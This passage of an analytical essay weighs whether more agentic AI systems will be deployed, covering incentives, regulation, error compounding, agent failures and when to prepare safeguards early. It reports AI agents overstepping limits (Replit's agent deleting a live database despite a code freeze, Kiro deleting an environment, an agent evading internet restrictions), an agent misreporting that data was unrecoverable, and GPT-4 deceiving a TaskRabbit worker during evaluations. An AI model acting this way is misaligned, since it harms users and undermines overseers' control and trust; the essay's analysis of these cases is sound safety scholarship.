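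The first reason does motivate many people who use agents. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of those with deployed agents wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save working hours. There is much less evidence that the second reason motivates them. Companies that fix the order of an agent's steps give up most of the chance that it will find an unexpected method, so they seem to want familiar work done faster.

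The effect on profits is less clear. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same as a year earlier, although many more large organisations were scaling up their use of agents. About a fifth said running costs had limited their use of AI. Yet most planned to spend more. Four in five said AI had made them personally more productive, and nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

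So the expectation of profit has been enough to get companies to adopt agents, even though most can't yet see that profit in their accounts. It has had less effect on how much agency each agent gets. Each extra step an agent takes without supervision saves some labour but adds a risk of error, and a company that wants to make money will stop adding steps when the risk outweighs the saving.

### Military rivalry and prestige

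The military argument was that if one country's armed forces adopted more agentic systems, others would have to follow. Chan and colleagues cited the UK's defence AI strategy, which called AI an area of "geostrategic competition". Later events fit the argument. In August 2023, the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop agentic AI for military tasks.

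These announcements and budgets are better evidence of intent than of use. Many military drones also have narrow tasks with little underspecification, so deploying a large number of them would not mean that each had much agency. US policy still requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this leaves room for a great deal of autonomy in other work, such as planning and intelligence. Armed forces publish little about the permissions they give AI systems, so outsiders know more about the rivalry than about its results.

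Prestige is even harder to test. Chan and colleagues quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as calling the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "a great and glorious goal". Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which shows that curiosity doesn't always outweigh other concerns. But research on agents kept growing after he left. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

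Prestige alone can't explain that growth, because companies were hiring and investing in the field at the same time. Prestige also does little to encourage deployment, since a hospital or an insurer gains little status from being the first to rely on an agent.

### Regulation

In 2023, Chan and colleagues called this area "effectively unregulated" and saw no clear prospect of that changing soon. This was their least accurate expectation. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following year. The draft they described sorted AI systems mainly by use, but the final law also imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Its criteria for identifying the riskiest models include their level of autonomy and the tools they can access. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed.

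These laws make companies assess and report risks, but they put few direct limits on agency. The EU's Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but most coding and browser agents fall outside that category. The two state laws apply to companies that train very large models. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and many come from companies that don't train models that large. A company that builds a browser agent on someone else's model can therefore give the agent level 5 autonomy without coming under either state law.

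Staufer and colleagues conclude from the missing safety information that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require it. Anthropic argues that laws should not prescribe particular forms of supervision, such as human approval of every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its data partly support it, since experienced users step in more often after they stop approving each action. Requiring developers to publish safety tests would not conflict with Anthropic's argument, and it would address the lack of safety information.

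Some resistance has come from other companies rather than lawmakers. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's website. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent that shops or books travel depends on access to other companies' sites, so those companies can restrict what it does even where no AI law applies.

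## Will failures keep more agentic systems out of use?

A company may turn down a more agentic system because the system fails too often or because a single failure would do too much damage. This objection to the deployment forecast doesn't depend on slow technical progress.

### Systems that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work". From a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself reportedly caused harm. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. Others had design faults or lacked safety features, broke down in conditions their makers hadn't foreseen, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

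Chan and colleagues raised this work as an objection to their own forecast. An agent chooses its own method, so its user has less chance to spot a mistake before it takes effect. If ordinary AI products already fail this often, buyers have good reason to avoid products that work with less supervision.

But most of the failures that Raji and colleagues describe happened in systems already in use. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transport authority ran a facial-recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, then went ahead with the programme. Failure doesn't always prevent deployment, but a database of failures can't show how often it does, because a system that nobody adopts rarely harms anyone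 and so rarely gets into the database.

Chan and colleagues agree that failures are a barrier to deployment and say they would welcome restrictions on it, but they consider the barrier weak. Large investments sustain hype, so buyers act on what they have heard a system can do. The people who choose a system are also seldom the ones it harms. Michigan chose MIDAS, for example, but its errors harmed people claiming benefits.

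Newer evidence supports the point about hype. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives. Of these, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had already introduced. The survey concerns staffing, not agents, but it shows managers acting on performance they haven't yet seen. But hype explains a first purchase better than a renewal, because a customer who has watched an agent fail no longer has to rely on the advertising.

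### Slow adoption where errors are costly

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, gives a more general reason to expect restraint. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and they expect the economic effects to take decades. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. In most of them, organisations still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because it is hard to foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work.

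Their example is a tool that the hospital-records software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having noticed the sepsis first. The case is a reason for hospitals to be cautious, but it is poor evidence that they are, because they were already using the tool.

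Errors with serious consequences also slow down learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because practice on real roads puts people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents that book travel or serve customers to fall somewhere in between. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarizes his related point that people may be reluctant to act as guinea pigs while developers work out the faults.

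Adoption can be slow even when a technology works. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much productivity out of electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated this argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, listing product development, changes to workflows and regulation among the causes of delay. An agent that never failed would still face these delays, so low adoption alone can't show that failures deter buyers.

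Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Chan and colleagues that companies neglect safety when other people suffer the consequences of failure. A self-driving car company's reputation suffers at once after a crash because people can usually trace the harm to the product, whereas even researchers disagree about whether a social media feed is to blame when its users are harmed. The two sides disagree about how often companies can escape the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think markets and regulation will make companies bear them in most high-stakes uses, while Chan and colleagues expected developers and buyers to overcome or ignore such barriers under pressure to deploy.

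### How errors add up over a long task

Agents have a particular problem with reliability because small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n independent steps is

P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
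| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it could make only one error in about 950 steps. The ten-step limits that many companies set for their agents therefore seem sensible, since an agent with 99% accuracy completes 90% of ten-step tasks.

Checking changes the result considerably. Suppose that a check after each step catches an error with probability c, and the agent then undoes the step and tries once more. The chance of getting a step right becomes

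q = p + (1 − p) × c × p

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a check that catches half of all errors raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to about 60%. A check that catches nine in ten raises it to 90%, without any improvement in the underlying model.

This only works if the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a file that has no backup. Checking those steps afterwards can't help, so the success rate falls from 90% to 82%. The ten irreversible steps carry about as much risk as the other 90 combined. If a person reviews those ten before the agent carries them out, and also catches nine errors in ten, the rate returns to 90%. The company needs ten approvals instead of 100, so it can leave most of the work to the agent and restrict only a few permissions.

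Real errors aren't independent, and METR's results show that the simple formula underestimates how well agents do on long tasks. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 50% time horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so its 50% horizon would be about 84 minutes, but METR estimated 289 minutes. The agent may have recovered from some of its mistakes, and some tasks were probably much harder for it than others of the same length.

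Checking can also be less useful when errors are not independent. If the same model does the work and checks it, a misunderstanding that causes an error may also hide it. A buyer therefore needs to know how consistent an agent is and whether its failures are predictable, as well as its average score. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

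### Developers and companies that held back

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the clearest recent example of a developer holding back. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, it said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

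These pauses mainly slowed development, but another decision directly affected deployment. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. This kind of failure matters more as a system gains agency, because a user who approves a goal rather than each step depends on the agent to respect the limits of the request.

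OpenAI itself bore much of the burden of this restraint, through delayed research and a product it couldn't sell. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about seven weeks after the report. It also continued with other plans for more agentic products, and described its always-on "dots" agents the day after the report.

Some companies have abandoned a product. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck first. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit after a fatal crash in 2018. Narayanan and Kapoor compare both companies with Waymo, which deployed more cautiously, had better safety results and became the market leader. They believe that safety contributed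 to Waymo's success. Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and Cruise and Uber were also losing a lot of money, but losing its permits clearly set Cruise back. The failures drove two companies out of the market, but self-driving cars remained on the roads.

McDonald's made a smaller retreat in 2024, when it ended a test of automated order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs. Customers had posted videos of wrong orders, so some of the harm fell on them. The company said it still expected to use voice ordering in its restaurants. The consulting firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last of these reasons directly concerns the harm a failure might do.

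### Agents that failed and stayed in use

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days vibe coding an app, which means building it by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything, and had repeated the instruction in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

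The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he tried anyway and got it back. Someone who trusted the agent's account of its own error would have treated the deletion as permanent. SaaStr explains that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Lemkin suffered most of the immediate harm, in lost time and worry. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund. The people whose records the agent deleted had no say in the matter, but the records were recovered, so they suffered no lasting loss.

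Within 72 hours, Masad announced several changes. Replit had used one database for both testing and live data, and would now separate the two and confine the agent to the test version by default. It improved its backups, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. But Lemkin's company pointed out that none of this would enforce a code freeze, so the agent could still ignore an instruction to leave the code alone.

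Lemkin went back to using the agent. By late 2025, he had built more than ten apps with it that people had used over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025). Those are his own figures, which he had presented at Replit, but they leave little doubt that he kept using it. In September 2025, Replit released a new version of the agent that it said could work by itself for up to 200 minutes. The new version could plan over longer periods than the one that deleted the database but had less direct access to live data, so Dung's rule would rank neither above the other.

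Vanlightly recounts that a few days after Lemkin's case, another coding agent, Google's Gemini CLI, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells, change a live system in December 2025. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the incident had affected only a tool that cloud customers use to track their spending, in one region of China. It blamed user error, saying the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

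Amazon's customers lost access to the tool, and its staff had to restore it. The company then required a second person to review access to live systems, but it kept selling Kiro, the agent involved, and encouraging its own engineers to use it. Amazon attributed the failure to permissions, so it could restrict those and keep the agent. This explanation suits a company that sells the agent, but it isn't wrong, because the agent couldn't have deleted the environment without permission to do so.

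### When failure delays use and when it narrows permissions

Failure delays deployment most when the harm is severe, people can trace it to the product, and removing a few permissions wouldn't make the system safe. A robotaxi can't carry passengers without controlling the car, so Cruise couldn't keep its service running by giving the software less to do. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authorised scope may also work around a restriction. OpenAI could have released the model as a chatbot without tools, but customers would have had little reason to prefer that to a product they already had.

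A company that can separate the dangerous actions from the rest of the work usually does so and keeps the agent. Replit and Amazon did this within weeks or months. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) goes further and proposes requiring explicit authorisation, continuous auditing and a way to reverse every action an agent takes by itself. He gives no test results, and a payment or an email can't always be reversed. Narrower permissions count against the deployment forecast while they last, because they lower directness of impact. But they also make it easier for a cautious company to start using an agent, so more agents may come into use.

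Frequent failures may do little to keep agents out of use when their work is easy to check. AI as Normal Technology cites a study in which open-source developers who had agreed to have their sessions logged kept only 44% of the code that agents produced, but carried on using the agents. In another study, of 100,000 developers, agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is because people still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. Unreliable agents can therefore spread quickly through a profession whose members spend much of their day supervising them.

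Narayanan and Kapoor describe reports of deleted databases as "man bites dog" stories, which attract attention because such careless use of AI is rare. That may be true among professional programmers, but news reports are a poor measure of how rare careless use is, because many failures are harder to notice than a deleted database, which is obvious within minutes. A wrongly rejected application, for example, may look like any other rejection. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

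The 2023 reply to the objection is most convincing for this less visible kind of failure. Lemkin could see what had gone wrong, complain to a larger audience than most customers have, and take his business elsewhere. Someone wrongly accused of fraud by a state agency can't switch to another agency, and may need years to prove that the software made a mistake. If the agency saves money in the meantime, it has little reason to stop using the system or limit what it may do.

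## When is it better to prepare early than to wait for evidence?

If more agentic AI systems are coming, but nobody knows exactly when or what they will look like, researchers, companies and lawmakers can either design tests, standards and rules for them now or wait until they know more. Expecting to learn more is a good reason to wait, as long as there will still be time to use that knowledge.

### The case for waiting

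In June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because turbojets didn't exist, but engineers later made them very reliable. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun also expected developers not to build a system they found unsafe. LeCun told Time that anyone can imagine ways for an engine to blow up, but making a reliable one takes expert knowledge of a particular design, and researchers don't yet have a good design for a superintelligent system.

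Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had made a similar comparison some years earlier, saying in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both problems were so distant that he didn't know how to work on them productively. He told a conference in 2016 that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

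The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more general reason to wait in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He calls it nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what it will be like and what would help. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. People who start later also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

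Early safety work can become outdated, and AI agents change quickly enough to make this a serious concern. If their time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete) double every seven months, they grow about 35-fold in three years. A three-year project on agent safety may therefore produce safeguards for systems that nobody uses any more.

The history of jet aircraft both supports and weakens LeCun's argument. In 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight because repeated pressurisation had weakened their cabins. Someone who worried about turbojet safety in 1930 would probably have studied the engine and missed this danger. But waiting for evidence can mean waiting for accidents. Engineers found the cause only after passengers had died, and Time's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands.

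LeCun and Ng were also talking about systems much further in the future. Coding agents with access to live databases already exist, and the next versions will probably share most of their parts. An engineer working on agent safety in 2026 can therefore study working systems, as jet engine researchers could in 1945 but not in 1930.

### The case for starting early

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know which changes it will need. By the time its harms are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

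The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, shows how quickly a protocol can become harder to change. Its first version, from November 2024, had no rules for checking whether an agent was authorised to use a tool, and its developers added some in March 2025. Stein measured so much growth in downloads that a change affecting a few early users at the start of 2025 would have affected a large industry a year later.

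Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring technologies that people can correct later, rather than trying harder to predict the future. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies. For agents, the remedies could mean activity logs, backups, permissions that are easy to withdraw, and software that works with more than one company's model. These measures would help with many kinds of agent, so the objection that early work may aim at the wrong system applies less to them.

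The dilemma is also more severe for some risks than others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, societies have often managed new technologies well when they caused harm in familiar ways. For example, a new factory process may still burn ordinary fuel, which produces pollution that regulators know how to measure. Civil aviation has become very safe in part because precautions are built into its equipment, procedures and training. Risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability.

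Early work on the risks of AI agents can be quite specific when the risks resemble ones that software companies already handle. Replit's agent deleted a live database because it had access it didn't need, and companies have long used backups and separate test data to guard against that kind of accident. Other risks are harder to plan for because they depend on how people and other agents respond. If millions of agents start buying and negotiating for their users, for example, the effects will depend on what sellers and other agents do. Early work on that can measure what is happening and keep options open, but it can't yet provide detailed rules.

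Another reason to start early is that laws can take years to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, with many duties taking effect later. If a law takes three years to pass, a government that waits for clear evidence of harm before starting on one lets the harm continue for at least three more years.

Ord's essay also gives reasons to do some kinds of work early:

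- Course setting means finding out whether a field is working on the right problem. The sooner it changes direction, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or better organisation, which are more useful the longer people have to use them.
- Growth means attracting people and money. Ord thought that an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
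- Serial depth means that some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't start on a skyscraper's tenth floor before they finish the ninth. Adding people later can't fully make up for a late start.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested lead times of only a couple of years. He concluded that people should build general resources first and leave most research on specific risks until later. But he expected to have decades, and cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

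More agentic systems arrive every few months, so the same reasoning now favours more direct work. People can see the systems better, general investments have less time to pay off, and work that has to happen in sequence needs to start sooner. Ord remains unsure when more advanced AI will arrive. Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord thinks artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do most intellectual work, could easily be more than a decade away. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio of work, so different people can reasonably prepare for different dates.

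### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the arguments fit together. Suppose a new kind of agent will cause a loss of $100 million. Preparation takes three years, costs $5 million and halves the loss. A team can start now or wait two years to learn more. If it waits, there is a probability p that the agents will arrive before its work is ready. Unfinished work doesn't reduce the loss, but the team still pays for it.

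If the team starts now, it gains 50 − 5 = 45. If it waits, it can expect to gain

(1 − p) × 50 − 5

The team bears the cost either way, so it cancels out and starting now is better by 50p. That is an advantage of 10 if p is 20%, but only 2.5 if p is 5%.

This calculation assumes that early work is as good as later work. Suppose instead that it is half as effective, because the team partly prepared for the wrong system, so it avoids only 25. The team can then treat it as insurance and redo the work at full cost when it knows more. The early work only matters if the agents arrive before the later work is ready. If the chance of that is 20%, the early work is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5. It also costs 5, so the team breaks even.

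| Chance that later work is too late | Early work | Net gain from starting now | Net gain from waiting | Advantage of starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Fully effective | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 5% | Fully effective | 45 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | Half as effective, repeated later | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 20% | Half as effective, not repeated | 20 | 35 | −15 |

The last row shows the danger of preparing early and then treating the problem as solved. If waiting has a 20% chance of being too late, early work that replaces later work must be at least 80% as effective as the later work to be worthwhile. Early work that the team will repeat can be much less effective, provided it takes few resources.

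The probability p is the chance that the agents arrive in the fourth or fifth year from now, because work that starts now is ready in three years and work that starts in two years is ready in five. If the agents arrive within three years, the work won't be ready under either plan, and the team would need quicker measures, such as restricting permissions.

The model leaves out several things that would change the result. Someone else might have done the work anyway, which makes starting early less valuable, and an unfinished project may still help a little, which makes waiting less risky. In favor of starting early, early work can show people what to do later, and if Collingridge is right that control gets harder with time, later preparation would avoid less than half of the loss. The model also treats the loss as a single event, although a real harm may be irreversible or recur every year,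 and it assumes that preparing does no harm. Nobody knows p precisely, but the calculation shows that even a fairly small chance of being too late can justify early work that takes few resources.

### Which future systems are close enough to study?

Anticipatory ethics tries to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its design. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers this work especially useful when the technology is progressing rapidly, research results could soon be in use across society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence those outcomes in advance.

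METR's measurements show that agents clearly meet the first condition. Lazar acknowledges that the second is more contentious, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect new AI methods to spread slowly. He replies that, with a single update, companies can add a new model to software that billions of people already use. By late 2026, the evidence supported both sides. OpenAI released Astra soon after first warning about it, but many companies in Pan and colleagues' survey still kept their agents to a few steps at a time. New models reach people quickly, but organisations take much longer to rely on them, so preparation is more urgent for a programmer's coding agent than for an agent used by a hospital.

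Lazar's third condition seems easy to accept. The fourth holds more strongly for AI than for many other technologies, because developers can directly change how an agent behaves. Ethicists could advise on whether to allow human cloning, for instance, but had little influence over how it worked.

Lazar proposes limiting speculation to a "technological horizon", the range of futures that we can understand reasonably well from today's AI systems and institutions. Within it, people should ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if agents gained a particular ability. Agents might stall for years because they remain unreliable, match a competent person at any computer task, or far surpass people. Researchers can study the consequences of each without deciding which is most likely.

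If AI agents can carry out long tasks in an economy where a few technology companies own the main platforms, they will tend to concentrate power further. Regulation or competition could counteract this tendency, but people can also prepare for it now, such as by designing agents that don't depend on one platform.

This is a good answer to the turbojet comparison for the next few generations of agents, which will probably resemble present ones. But it leaves open how much to spend on preparation. Researchers can imagine far more scenarios than they can study, and to choose among them they still need a rough idea of how likely and how harmful each one is.

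It is also unclear how far the horizon extends. Lazar thinks that even AI that rapidly transforms every part of society may be within it, because such AI would probably come from today's leading companies and resemble today's systems. He suggests preparing the equivalent of standard operating procedures, which people could adapt at short notice. For anything beyond the horizon, he thinks it is probably better to collect more evidence first.

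Lazar's best example of success is research on discrimination. Early studies showed that machine-learning systems could treat minorities unfairly, and he credits them with keeping the actual harm lower than many people had feared. He may be right, but early work is hard to judge even afterwards, because the record can look the same whether people prevented a harm or it was never likely.

### How much evidence should a law require?

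Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of a risk before governments regulate it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, after he and several members of Congress objected that it addressed harms nobody had observed. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to delay new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

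Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and technology companies fund much of their work. A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

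Casper and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they consider it a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

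They list 15 such measures and check which ones seven governments had adopted by February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine. The UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. None of the seven governments had given courts the power to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

California's later law fits the distinction between substantive and process rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which centred on a substantive rule that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly imposes process rules, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The distinction may not have been why he treated the two bills differently.

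The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors set a high standard of evidence only for policies that are hard to reverse, and also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues consider these proposals too vague because they don't say what regulators should do. They also criticise five of the 17 authors for not disclosing ties to companies that AI regulation could affect. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument for evidence is wrong.

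Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the disadvantages of mandatory registration "practically negligible". The paperwork may be easy to complete, but regulators can end up with completed forms instead of the knowledge the forms were meant to produce. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how environmental impact assessments, which were supposed to inform decisions in advance, sometimes became largely procedural. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues want regulators to see unredacted documents. California's regulator receives only summaries of assessments of internal use, so it may learn little from them. Process rules are worth adopting early if a competent official can check the results.

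### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is meant to avoid acting too early or too late. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes the basic form as a commitment to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Nobody has to predict when the capability will appear, and developers avoid most of the burden if it never does.

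Such a commitment still has to allow for lead times. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and is needed once agents reach a dangerous time horizon. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in that year, so the developer has to start building when agents are at less than a third of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, the developer has to start at an eighth of that level. A commitment that takes effect only when a model reaches the dangerous level will be too late unless the safeguard already exists or the developer is willing to stop and wait.

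Choosing the threshold is difficult for the same reason any early work is. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky suggests treating risk management like an AI product, by releasing an early version and improving it. This is sensible, but frequent revision makes it easier for a company to weaken inconvenient commitments.

Anthropic's earlier policies linked levels of capability to safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't meet them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling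 Policy* now relies more on published risk reports, which the company aims to have outside experts review.

Karnofsky, who supported the change, had warned in 2024 that responsible developers might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, according to a comment quoting him on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He also writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, examines whether Anthropic broke its promises. Whatever the original intention, a commitment offers little protection if a company abandons it when competition increases, because that is when it matters most.

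If-then commitments seem to work better when they require a safeguard that a developer can afford to adopt alone. For example, after classifying Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", OpenAI restricted the riskiest uses and still sold the model. A long pause costs far more and gives competitors an advantage, so enforcing it probably requires a law or an agreement between companies.

Even if companies don't keep to thresholds, writing them down early makes it easier to notice if people are gradually accepting behaviour they once considered alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, asks which warning signs people might have chosen in 2020, including behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned. It argues that models have since shown all or nearly all of these signs, and that companies should therefore pause. That conclusion is too quick, because someone choosing the signs in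 hindsight can pick ones that models have already shown. A list actually written in 2020 would have avoided this problem.

### What early work on agents achieved

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers gave it a simple scaffold that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, but it failed. In the best-known part of the trial, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had to help it use the website, so this did not show that it could act independently.

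A sceptic could have called the trial premature, since it tested for an extreme ability in a model that could barely use a browser. A test that every model fails also reveals little about how fast models are improving. The team, which became METR in December 2023, soon began to use tasks of varying difficulty, and this led to the time horizons it published in 2025.

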